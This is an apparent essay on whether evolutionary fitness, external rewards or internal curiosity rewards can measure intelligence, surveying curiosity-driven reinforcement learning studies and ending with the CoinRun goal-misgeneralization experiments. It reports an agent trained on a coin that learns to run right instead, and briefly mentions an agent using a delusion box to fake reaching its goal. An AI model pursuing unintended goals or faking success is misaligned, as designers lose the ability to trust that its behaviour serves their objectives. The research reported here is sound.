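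Contraception separates the two scores more sharply. It lets people have the pleasure and closeness of sex, which selection presumably made rewarding because it led to children, without having the children. This doesn't always reduce fitness, since parents who space out births may raise more children to adulthood. But two couples might both want no children, and one might understand their method and use it carefully for 20 years while the other keeps making mistakes and has three. The second couple would have higher fitness, although the first was better at getting what both wanted.

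| Couple | Children | Success at their own aim |
|---|---|---|
| Use contraception carefully | 0 | Complete |
| Use contraception carelessly | 3 | Failed three times |

If we score intelligence by number of children, the careless couple count as more intelligent because they made more mistakes. Few people would accept that. Using contraception well takes some knowledge of how reproduction works and the foresight to act on something that would happen nine months later. A measure of intelligence should detect these abilities.

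The careful couple differ from Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, though the two may look alike. That agent used its delusion box to fake reaching a goal it had. The couple did not want children and are not deceived about whether they have any. They have only failed to do something that selection favors.

A defender of fitness can object that the number of children is the wrong thing to count. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as the number of offspring that an animal of a given design will produce on average, not as a property of an individual. The two couples presumably have nearly the same inherited design, so their fitness would be about the same and neither would count as less intelligent.

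On this reply, the careful couple avoid a low score only because they are no longer scored. Their policy, in Legg and Hutter's sense, includes everything they have learned and decided, and its expected number of children is still close to 0. Fitness in Grafen's sense applies to what they inherited, which they share with the careless couple and most other people. It could help us judge how well selection designed human beings, but not which of two people is cleverer.

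### Objections to scoring by fitness

The objection that evolution has no aims comes from Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*. Natural selection resembles goal-seeking because its feedback makes designs that reproduce well more common. People find it easy to think in terms of purposes, so they say that the goal of evolution is fitness, and then treat this as the goal of each organism. Tooby and Cosmides call this an error that confuses the process that built the mechanisms with the mechanisms themselves. On this view, fitness is a poor stand-in for a designer's objective, since there was no designer.

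One reply is that Deep Blue also just carries out its instructions, yet nobody minds if we say it was trying to win. But Deep Blue evaluates positions by how good they are for winning, so it still pursues a win when circumstances change, such as when it faces a new opponent. If people pursued fitness this way, they would lose interest in a sweet taste or sex once they knew it could not lead to descendants, and they generally don't.

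Fitness can serve as a score without anyone holding it as an aim. Singh and colleagues require only that fitness be a function that assigns a number to a life. Tooby and Cosmides also allow that it can be useful to think of organisms as maximising fitness, as long as we remember that this is a metaphor. But if fitness is nobody's aim, there must be some other reason to make it the standard. The usual reason is that past fitness explains why animals have the rewards they have. That is a reason to use fitness to explain their design, but not obviously a reason to use it to judge their intelligence.

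The choice of environment causes a separate problem. Tooby and Cosmides argue that present conditions don't explain an organism's present design, and that its behaviour is still adaptive only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the relevant ways. Symons adds that an environment is new to a species if even one feature the species is adapted to falls outside that feature's historical range. Gravity hasn't changed for people, but fast food and tobacco are new, and Symons reports that some hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest in Central Africa will walk for hours to get enough tobacco to smoke for half a day.

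If we score people's design by fitness in present conditions, the score probably fell when reliable contraception became available, although nobody's brain had changed. If we use ancestral conditions, the score stays the same, but it doesn't measure how well people cope with chess, written contracts or anything else their ancestors never met. Other scores of this type also depend on a choice of environments. Singh and colleagues' definition needs a distribution of them, and Υ includes every computable environment, so it doesn't single out any period. Anyone using fitness still has to say which environments they mean and why.

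Counting offspring is also poor evidence of how well something works. Symons gives the example of fever. If fever helps mammals fight infection, the ones with the highest fevers may still have the fewest offspring, because they were the sickest. Nor would anyone test whether the lens of the eye is for focusing by comparing the family sizes of people whose eyes focus light in different places, since the lens's structure already makes this clear. Intelligence may be similar, in that we could examine how well a brain solves problems without counting its owner's children.

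### Very fit and not very clever

A bacterium that divides once an hour has more than 16 million descendants after a day if they all survive. If fitness measured intelligence across species, bacteria would rank far above people. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) similarly objects that definitions based on adapting to the environment would count bacteria as intelligent.

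Chen considers the defence that adapting is not enough, and that an intelligent organism must also accomplish various meaningful tasks in diverse environments. Chen answers that some viruses infect hosts of several species, tardigrades (microscopic animals) can adapt to freezing temperatures and high pressures, and small jumping spiders use different movements to catch different kinds of prey, yet people usually credit all of these with little or no intelligence.

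The examples are not equally good. A tardigrade may simply be tough, which has little to do with choosing what to do. The jumping spider chooses its movements to suit its prey, so it seems reasonable to give it a little credit. Legg and Hutter's measure would also require more than any of these organisms can do, because it varies the goal as well as the surroundings.

Chen suggests that the definition could count only adaptations that come from the individual's own beliefs and desires. This would exclude the bacterium and the virus but bring back the individual's own goals, which scoring by fitness was supposed to replace. Another version, by the AI researcher Pei Wang, judges how well a system uses limited knowledge and resources, and doesn't require it to succeed. Chen reports a survey in which 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than with any of the other eight.

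A simpler answer is to compare fitness only between individuals that have the same body and live in the same conditions. Singh and colleagues did this with agents that had the same senses, actions, learning method and range of worlds. The agents differed only in their rewards and in two learning settings, so any difference in fitness had to come from those. This restriction avoids having to rank people against bacteria, but it means the measure is no longer universal. It is also hard to find living animals that differ only in how well they think.

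If an animal's rewards could be converted into fitness, the two would give a single score. Teichmann, Alonso and Broom, in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, say that rewards reflect some part of fitness, but that researchers have yet to establish a general relationship between them. They model a predator that cannot tell toxic prey from harmless imitators. They calculate how nourishing its prey must be by assuming that evolution has settled into a state where the predator's gains from hunting exactly balance its costs. The result is an amount of energy, which they note is not the usual count of surviving offspring. The method also assumes that the predator is already well adapted to its surroundings, and sweeteners and contraception call that assumption into question for people.

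### Comparing people with machines

We can't use fitness to compare a person with a program that doesn't reproduce, so the comparison needs another reward. Chen argues that this creates a dilemma between rewards external to the subject, such as points or marshmallows, and internal ones, such as the release of dopamine in the brain.

External rewards mean different things to different subjects. Chen imagines comparing people and AI agents on a puzzle game. The agent probably aims only for a high score, while a person may care more about enjoying the game and give up some points for it. Suppose the agent scores 900 points and the person 700. The person may be worse at puzzles or may have spent longer on the ones she liked, and we can't tell which from the scores. The same problem arises when comparing people. In the marshmallow experiment, children who put off eating a marshmallow get more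 of them, but a child who dislikes marshmallows has little reason to try.

Internal rewards would allow for these preferences, but while we can read off how much reward an AI agent has accumulated, we can't do the same for a person. Chen adds that even if we could, we would need a way to compare the two kinds of reward. It isn't clear that a person has a single total, because the brain processes reward through several chemicals, and no amount of food makes up for a lack of sleep.

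Experimenters can reduce the external side of the dilemma by telling people to aim for the highest score and paying them for each point. Some will still care more than others, but if the person in the example had been paid well for every point, her 700 would be better evidence of what she can do. Chen considers a similar solution, assuming that all subjects pursue the external reward. The comparison is then fair, but Chen thinks the definition amounts to little more than solving complex problems and no longer accounts for things like delayed gratification. A child who waits and gets a second marshmallow may have planned it or may have been lucky. This seems a smaller problem for a measure like Υ, which adds up reward over a whole run and over many environments, since a child would rarely be lucky every time.

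Measuring an agent against its own internal reward is harder, even when the agent isn't a person. Chen thinks that two AI agents can be compared fairly by using the same reward for both, which works if both were built to pursue it. If their internal rewards differ, we learn nothing from comparing their totals, even if we know them exactly, as with the two box-opening agents that had −100 and about −433. With programs, we can at least look up each reward function and work out the best and worst totals it allows. To do this for a person, we would need to know how rewarding she finds different things, and then how much of that reward the best possible player could have got from the same puzzle game.

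## Agents driven by curiosity

When a program explores out of curiosity, we can calculate its reward because its designers wrote that reward as a formula, whereas we can't look up how rewarding a person finds a puzzle. Researchers often let such programs play video games that keep a score, without letting them learn from the score. Each run then gives two totals for the same agent, the game's points (R_E) and the curiosity reward (R_I).

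*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, and not on hidden properties of the environment. Curiosity rewards fit this definition. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, add that an extrinsic reward doesn't depend on the agent's past experience. A game pays the same points for the same brick every time, but a curious agent that has seen the brick break often enough gets almost nothing for seeing it again. (Sorg's bird, rewarded for actions it had not taken recently, was similar.)

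### A reward for wrong predictions

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one of the earliest curiosity rewards, which an agent earns by predicting badly. Besides the part that chooses actions, the agent has a predictor that guesses the next observation from the current observation x_t and action a_t. When the next observation arrives, the agent's reward is the size of the predictor's error. The predictor then trains on that observation, so the same action in the same place should earn less reward next time.

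Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use this version:

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here f is the predictor, and φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. The bars and the square mean that we subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the results. If the predictor predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the features are actually (0, 1), the reward is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

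Prediction errors tend to be large where the agent has spent little time or where events are complicated, so an agent that seeks errors should end up in unfamiliar places. The formula is a special case of surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, an outcome predicted with probability 1/8 gives a reward of 3 bits, and one predicted with certainty gives no reward.

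The choice of features matters a lot. When Burda and colleagues used raw pixels, the agents did badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors. Two other choices worked much better. One passes the image through a neural network with fixed random weights. The other, called inverse dynamics, trains a network to predict the agent's action from the images before and after it, which favours features the agent can control.

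### Playing games without the score

Burda and colleagues studied 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two tasks with simulated robots, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. In the games, the agents learned from curiosity alone, and the researchers used the scores only to evaluate them.

They also removed the signal that tells an agent its game has ended, because it can reveal the designer's objective. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive will score well without any information about points. Without the signal, losing a life is just another event, but the agents still learned to avoid it because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

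The curious agent got more points than a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games with inverse dynamics features, and in 70% with random features. Beating random play is a low bar, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the ball breaks more of them, so an agent looking for patterns it cannot predict also earns points. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

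Burda and colleagues suggest that these results partly reflect how games are designed. Game designers deliberately lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent rewarded for novelty often scores points too. Where novelty and points match less closely, the score becomes a poor guide to skill. In Pong, the curious agent's games kept getting longer after its score had levelled off, because it was maximising the number of bounces instead of trying to win. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator running the game. Keeping up a long rally takes much of the skill needed to win one, but the Pong score would not reflect that skill.

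In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues give two possible reasons. A game's points may have little to do with exploring, which would make them the wrong test, or the agent may explore inefficiently, which would make it bad at what it was built to do.

### The television problem

Some events are random, so no predictor can eliminate its errors on them, and an agent rewarded for those errors has a reason to keep coming back. Even if the predictor knew the exact probabilities, the agent's average reward would equal the event's entropy, a measure of how random it is. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing random images and never leaves it.

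Burda and colleagues didn't observe the problem in their games, so they built a maze to demonstrate it. The maze has nine rooms, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the last room. An agent with only this reward never found the goal, so it had nothing to learn from. An agent that also had the curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

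Those agents had a reward at the goal that could draw them away from the television. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested agents driven only by curiosity. The agents' world is a grid of 900 cells, each with a screen of 200 pixels that are either on or off. Each cell in the left half always shows the same picture, which a predictor can learn, while each cell in the right half shows a new random picture on every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary and moves for 35,000 steps.

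Within a few thousand steps, the agent rewarded for prediction error had stopped visiting the left half, which was the learnable one. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured each agent's prediction error on that half as the square root of the sum of squared errors. The error was 7.11 for the curious agent and 2.35 for an agent that had moved at random. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07, so the curious agent's predictor did no better on the left half than one that had learned nothing about it.

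### What the internal total measures

The agent in the random half still did very well by its own reward. The table gives rough calculations from the published set-up, not experimental results. The calculations leave out the researchers' rescaling of rewards and assume that each agent's reward equals the size of its prediction error, as in Bhaskara and Wang's version of Schmidhuber's reward.

| Agent | Reward per step | Error on the learnable half |
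|---|---|---|
| Stays in the random half, predictor has learned to answer "one half" | About 7.1 | About 7.1 |
| Goes anywhere, predictor never trains and always answers "one half" | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Goes anywhere, predictor never trains and guesses "on" or "off" at random | About 10 | About 10 |
| Stays in the learnable half after learning it well | About 1.9 | About 1.9 |

The last row uses the error that Bhaskara and Wang's best method reached. R_I ranks the agent that learned the most last and the agent with the worst predictor first. An agent whose predictor always answers "one half" earns the same amount whatever it does, like the silent coin player with a constant reward.

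Dividing by the best attainable total, as we did for the coin players, does not fix this. The agent in the random half earns almost as much as its predictor's errors allow, so it would score close to 1.

The table also shows a problem of scale. If the first and third agents stood side by side in the random half and moved identically, the third would earn about 40% more, only because it guesses more boldly. If we squared the errors, as Burda and colleagues do, the first agent's reward would rise from about 7 to 50 and the third's from about 10 to 100, although neither agent would have changed.

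Other curiosity rewards use different quantities, which have no common unit. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) lists several. One measures disagreement among several predictors, and another measures the distance between the new observation and the most similar one in memory. A third, random network distillation (RND), measures the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

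Burda and colleagues also divide each agent's rewards by a running estimate of how much its totals vary. This keeps the size of the rewards from destabilizing training, but it removes most of the information about size, so an agent that found ten times as much surprise throughout its life would end up with roughly the same total reward.

### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber proposed another reward in 1991, based on how much the predictor's error falls instead of on the error itself. After each step, the predictor trains once on what just happened, and the agent's reward is the predictor's error before training minus its error after. Random pictures should give little reward, because training doesn't help predict them. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists a reward based on the system's own improvement as one of the four defining features of computational curiosity, so the agent stuck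 in the random half would not qualify as curious.

Bhaskara and Wang extend this idea to everything the agent has seen. Each time the predictor trains, its error changes on every step in the agent's history, and they would like to pay for the total improvement. Calculating this directly would be very expensive, but most of the terms cancel. If the error on one step falls from 7 to 5, then to 3 and finally to 2, the improvements are 2, 2 and 1. They add up to 5, which is the first error minus the last. When later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the whole reward for a step is therefore

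r_t = (error now) − (error the finished predictor would make on the same step)

The finished predictor's error isn't available in advance, so the agent trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it. Estimating how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it, and the critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400 of 35,000.

All the agents in the comparison had the same kind of predictor, so the differences come from the rewards. Bhaskara and Wang averaged the results over five runs.

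| What the agent is paid for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it has rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one round of training | 2.94 |
| Nothing (moves at random) | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true minimum | 1.74 |

The simple version of the reward for improvement did worse than random movement, because a single before-and-after comparison is noisy. Random movement also works unusually well here, since the grid has no obstacles and a wandering agent soon drifts into the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang tested only this small world and say the method's behaviour in more complex settings is still unknown.

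Hou and colleagues tested a similar reward in larger environments. In their method, a second network estimates the predictor's previous error, and the agent's reward is that estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. In one test, with a simulated car in a valley, they measured the share of position and speed combinations that each agent reached. An agent with inverse dynamics features reached 91%, but only 13% after the researchers added an action that produced random observations. Coverage for the agent rewarded for improvement fell only from 77% to 67%. This was the best result with noise, although four other methods covered more without it.

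### Paying for information

Information gain measures learning more directly. It is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works, written

IG = KL(p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ))

θ stands for the possible descriptions of the environment, p(θ) for the agent's beliefs before seeing the data D, and p(θ | D) for its beliefs afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of beliefs is from the first.

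Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If the first toss shows tails, the agent knows the coin is fair and gains 1 bit of information about it. If the toss shows heads, the probability of two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, more tosses give it no information about the coin, but a reward equal to surprisal would still be 1 bit per toss. Orseau's entropy-seeking agent similarly remained attracted to coin tosses.

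Information gain takes a lot of computation in all but very simple environments, because the agent must track its beliefs about every possible description of the environment. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that their reward is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, so an agent is rewarded if and only if it learns something.

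These rewards make the internal total much more meaningful, because an agent can no longer get a high total without learning. But they measure how much an agent learns, not how much it knows. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely descriptions of its world can gain up to 10 bits. One that starts with two can gain at most 1 bit, and one that already knows the right description gains nothing, so a beginner can score higher than an expert. Even if we could measure information gain perfectly, we couldn't use it to rank two agents unless they started from the same beliefs.

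Bhaskara and Wang avoid this by ranking their agents on final error in the learnable half, which is a designer's objective. None of the agents received it as a reward, and the researchers could calculate it only because they knew which cells were learnable.

### Measuring curiosity from records of play

We can also measure curiosity in any agent, whatever reward it learned from. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded how agents behaved and then calculated how well each would have scored on several objectives. Of their seven agents, one did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned from the task reward alone. The other four learned from a reward for prediction error or for RND, each with and without the task reward. All seven played the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and five of them also played a version of Minecraft that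 rewards collecting wood. The researchers count each pairing of an agent with a game as a separate agent, which gives 26 agents and about 2.1 billion steps in total.

To make the calculations manageable, they shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then calculated three intrinsic objectives. Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often. Information gain measures how much an agent could have learned about which images follow which actions. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it sees next.

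They compared these with the task reward and with human similarity, which is the number of different images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. The table gives the correlations across all 26 pairings, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

| | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
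| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Input entropy, information gain and empowerment all correlate more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. Input entropy and information gain also correlate more strongly with human similarity than task reward does, while empowerment correlates with it about as strongly as task reward does. Matusch and colleagues conclude that researchers who want agents to behave like human players may do better with intrinsic objectives than with typical task rewards.

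Some of the results for Seaquest, a submarine game, show what is behind these figures:

| Agent | Task reward per step | Human similarity | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.155 | 0.0031 | 0.221 |
| Task reward only | 0.764 | 0.0015 | 0.194 |
| RND only | 0.142 | 0.0035 | 0.384 |
| Prediction error and task reward | 1.738 | 0.0037 | 0.278 |

The agent trained only on RND's curiosity reward got slightly less task reward than one that acted at random, but it had the highest information gain of all seven agents. The agent trained only on task reward saw fewer of the images that people see than the random agent did. The agent with the highest task reward was trained on both curiosity and task reward.

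The human comparison is limited because it records which images people and agents saw, not what they did. An agent that sees many different images is likely to see more of the ones people saw, so human similarity probably correlates with input entropy partly because of how it is measured. The overlap was also small, and even the most similar agents in Breakout had a similarity of only 0.035. The human recordings were short compared with the agents', and Matusch and colleagues didn't know what instructions the players had received. The agent that did nothing scored lowest on almost every measure, which presumably raises all the correlations.

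The information gain result also depends on how the researchers calculated it. A standard method that counts every repeated observation gave correlations of −0.44 with task reward and −0.36 with human similarity. They instead used a version that counts each distinct event once, reasoning that a repeat adds almost no information in nearly predictable games. This argument is sensible, but they also say they found this version more effective in practice. Their main conclusion about human similarity depends less on the method, since three of the four versions they tried correlated more strongly with human similarity than with task reward.

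Researchers are now making similar comparisons with other animals. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that people usually judge intrinsic objectives by how well agents perform on later tasks. It proposes that a good objective should also lead agents to reproduce the behaviour and neural activity of animals, in this case fruit flies.

### People and agents in the same world

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares people and agents in Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft. Players collect materials, make tools, eat, drink and fight in a world that changes each time they die and start again. The analysis covered 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or over. After a short video about the controls, participants played for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal or shown a score.

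The researchers trained three kinds of agent, 13 of each, for a million steps. NovelD earned intrinsic reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar parts of the game, an approach inspired by information gain. APT earned an entropy-based reward for reaching varied situations. The third kind earned an extrinsic reward tailored to the game, with 1 point for each new achievement in an episode, such as making a tool, and 0.1 points gained or lost as its health rose or fell. The researchers also included an agent that acted at random.

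They scored every player on five measures: the average share of achievements unlocked per episode, the share of the map visited, the share of achievements ever unlocked, and how broadly and deeply the player progressed through the sequence of achievements that depend on earlier ones.

Adults scored higher than the intrinsically motivated agents on all five measures, and higher than the children on all except breadth. The agent with the tailored reward beat both intrinsically motivated agents on most measures and roughly matched the adults on average achievements per episode, the measure closest to what it was rewarded for. The agents also needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar scores.

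Human players with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more achievements, but those with higher information gain did not. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that players can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. This result doesn't contradict Matusch and colleagues, who asked whether agents with high information gain see what people see, not whether they get further in the game.

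APT's internal reward was for entropy, yet it had the lowest entropy of the three trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues measured entropy over simplified descriptions of the game, which covered what the player was facing and carrying and any improvement in the player's condition, but not movement. APT's reward used a different, more abstract representation, so APT may have found plenty of variety that the researchers' measure did not capture. The same agent can therefore score differently on two measures that are both called entropy.

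The study's sample is small, and most participants had played video games before. Over three quarters of the children and about half of the adults had played Minecraft, so they probably knew that trees give wood and wood makes tools, while the agents had to discover this. The achievement scores also favour the agent with the tailored reward, since it was trained on almost the same thing. The researchers acknowledge that the information-based measures depend on how they simplified the game.

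### A lack of ability or the wrong question

The grid of screens gives the clearest evidence that a curious agent can do badly by its designer's standard without lacking ability. The agent in the random half finished with an error of 7.11, while one with the same kind of predictor and a better reward finished with 1.86. The first agent's predictor could have learned the left half, but the agent rarely went there. The case resembles that of the two birds that differed only in their rewards.

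A fairer test is what a curious agent can do in a new situation after it has explored. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then let them continue on other levels, still with only the curiosity reward. On the next level, which looks similar, agents with either kind of features had a strong advantage over agents trained from scratch. On a level set at night, only the agent with inverse dynamics features had this advantage. The agents had learned something useful that their score on the first level could not have fully measured.

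But a mismatch between an agent's reward and its designer's objective doesn't explain every low score. In Crafter, people received no more instruction than the curious agents and did better with far less practice. Their experience of other games is part of the reason, but probably not all of it. If the agents had simply been pursuing something other than achievements, we might expect them to do well on entropy or empowerment. But adults beat them on both, and even the agent trained on achievements did at least as well as the curious agents. Lidayan and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards need improvement, which seems right, although it is also possible that the learning method made poor use of good rewards.

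Today's curiosity rewards may also leave out much of what makes people effective explorers. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who wants to know how a dark fluid got onto a wall in a novel. She knows what she is missing, reads on to find out, and stops wondering once she knows. A reward for surprise isn't tied to a particular question, so nothing would count as an answer. The Crafter study gives a little evidence that having an aim helps. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as needing to find meat, unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Asking questions aloud showed no such link. Lidayan and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and say that a larger study should test it.

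*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) reports that agents built on language models, which developers typically optimise to finish a task in as few steps as possible, often fail to discover details of their environment. Such an agent could get full marks for the task but do badly on questions about its environment. A curious agent might do the reverse, and a test that only counted finished tasks would rank it lower even though it had learned more.

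## A game-playing agent that learned a goal other than its reward

The curious agents did badly at their designers' tasks because the designers had trained them on something else, but an agent can also miss its designer's objective after training on it. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the end of the level instead. They later expanded the paper as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization is now the usual name for this problem, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designer did not intend.

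### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must jump over obstacles and dodge enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so memorising one sequence of moves does not help. Koch and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with a standard reinforcement learning method.

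They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin unless it happened to run into it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A program that moved right, jumped right or moved down to the right at random got it in 55.50%, so by the designer's standard, 200 million steps of training had hardly helped. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent did not seek out the coin. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

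In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) got the same result with a different learning algorithm, averaged over ten training runs. They also tested the agent with an invisible coin, and its reward stayed almost the same, so the agent must have been hitting coins by chance.

### A third way to score the agent

In most of the earlier cases, the agent's internal reward differed from its designer's objective. Here both give 10 points for the coin, so the agent gets the same low score under R_I as under R_E. Neither reward describes what the agent does. After training, the reward has no further influence on the agent, because it picks its actions from the images alone.

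The third candidate is the learned goal, the aim that best describes the agent's behaviour. Koch and colleagues call this the behavioral objective and compare it to evolved human desires. In this comparison, the coin corresponds to evolutionary fitness, and reaching the end of the level corresponds to a taste for sugar.

Suppose a level has its coin on a ledge off the direct route. Collecting the coin ends the level. Four players might do as follows (this is an illustration, not an experimental result):

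| Player | Collects the coin | Reaches the end | Avoids every obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moves right at random, falls into lava | No | No | No |
| Goes for the coin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stands still at the start | No | No | Yes |

If we count coins, the trained agent does no better than the player that fell into the lava. If we count arrivals at the end, it does best, and the player that went for the coin, as the designer wanted, scores 0. If we count collisions, the trained agent ties with the player that went for the coin, but also with the one that never moved.

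We could fix this last problem by counting the obstacles each player gets past. The player that stands still would then score 0, but the player that goes for the coin would score less than the trained agent, only because it stops sooner. Counting obstacles therefore comes close to measuring how far right a player gets, which is the goal the trained agent learned.

Scoring by the learned goal has the same weakness as scoring the always-left agent by its presumed aim, because we choose the goal after watching the agent. Koch and colleagues partly guard against this by counting something as a goal only if it helps predict the agent's behaviour, and by excluding the goal of doing whatever this agent does. Reaching the end is a simple goal that predicts what the agent will do on levels it has never seen, and achieving it takes skill.

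### Measuring capability apart from the reward

Koch and colleagues claim that the agent's capabilities carried over to the new levels while its goal did not. To test this, they needed a measure of capability other than coins, so they counted a failure as one of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and as one of objective if it reached the end without getting the coin.

So their measure of capability is whether the agent can reach the end. That is reasonable for this agent, since in training it needed the same skills to reach the coin. But it would be unfair to an agent that had learned some other unexpected goal, such as staying on a safe platform near the start. The count would record that agent as stuck. (In a small gridworld, they also used a formal method that compares how well a path fits an agent with a goal and a mechanism without one.)

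The two kinds of failure may not be independent either. Koch and colleagues trained other agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and failures of objective became rarer as the percentage rose. A commenter on the researchers' summary, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), noted that 2% cut failures of objective to about a third, but that failures of capability became more frequent. The commenter guessed that these agents had learned to do something more complicated than run right but weren't yet competent at it. If so, an agent with a better goal could look less capable than one that just runs to the end.

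Shah and colleagues define capability differently. They consider a system capable of a task if it needs little further training or prompting to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in this sense, and otherwise call it a capability failure.

Armstrong and colleagues' results give some evidence that the CoinRun agent meets this condition. Their method produced two possible goals from the original rewards and images of the new levels, and a person could then pick the right one. After another 100,000 steps of training on that goal, compared with the original 200 million, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, the company that published the result owns the method, and they did not compare the agent with one trained from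 scratch.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives a cleaner measure by scoring skill and preference separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then tested them in mazes with two other objects, such as a green line and a yellow gem. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which ended the run. Trained agents took 4 steps on average and a random agent took 96. The researchers measured preference by which object the agent reached. An agent heading for one object runs into the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching one object in 80% of runs as a full preference.

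If the designer wanted agents to go for lines, an agent that always headed for the line would score about 80%, and an equally quick agent that always headed for the gem would score about 20%. Their step counts would show that the gem-seeking agent navigates just as well. This comparison works because the researchers knew which two goals to compare and made them about equally easy to reach. In a real application, we may not know the unintended goal until we see the agent pursue it.

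Keeping the two measures apart also matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planning agent with a good estimate of its goal but a poor model of how the world works. Giving this agent a better model improves its behaviour. But if an agent's estimate of the reward is systematically wrong, a better model can make its behaviour worse, because it then pursues the wrong goal more competently. A designer who saw only the CoinRun agent's low coin count might train it to jump better, and get an agent that runs past the coin more reliably.

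### Whether the agent has a goal at all

A sceptic could say that the agent has no goal of its own. On this view, it failed to learn the task and instead picked up a habit of moving right and jumping when something is in the way. "Reaching the end" would be only our description of where that habit leads.

One experiment by Koch and colleagues supports the sceptic. Their agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same aim should have stopped there or come back. The agent instead kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

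The agent overshot every time if its learned goal was to reach the wall, but succeeded every time if the goal was to move right. Koch and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned "move right", which is hard to tell apart from a habit. The learned goal therefore depends on which description we choose, and CoinRun's ordinary levels do not distinguish between these two descriptions.

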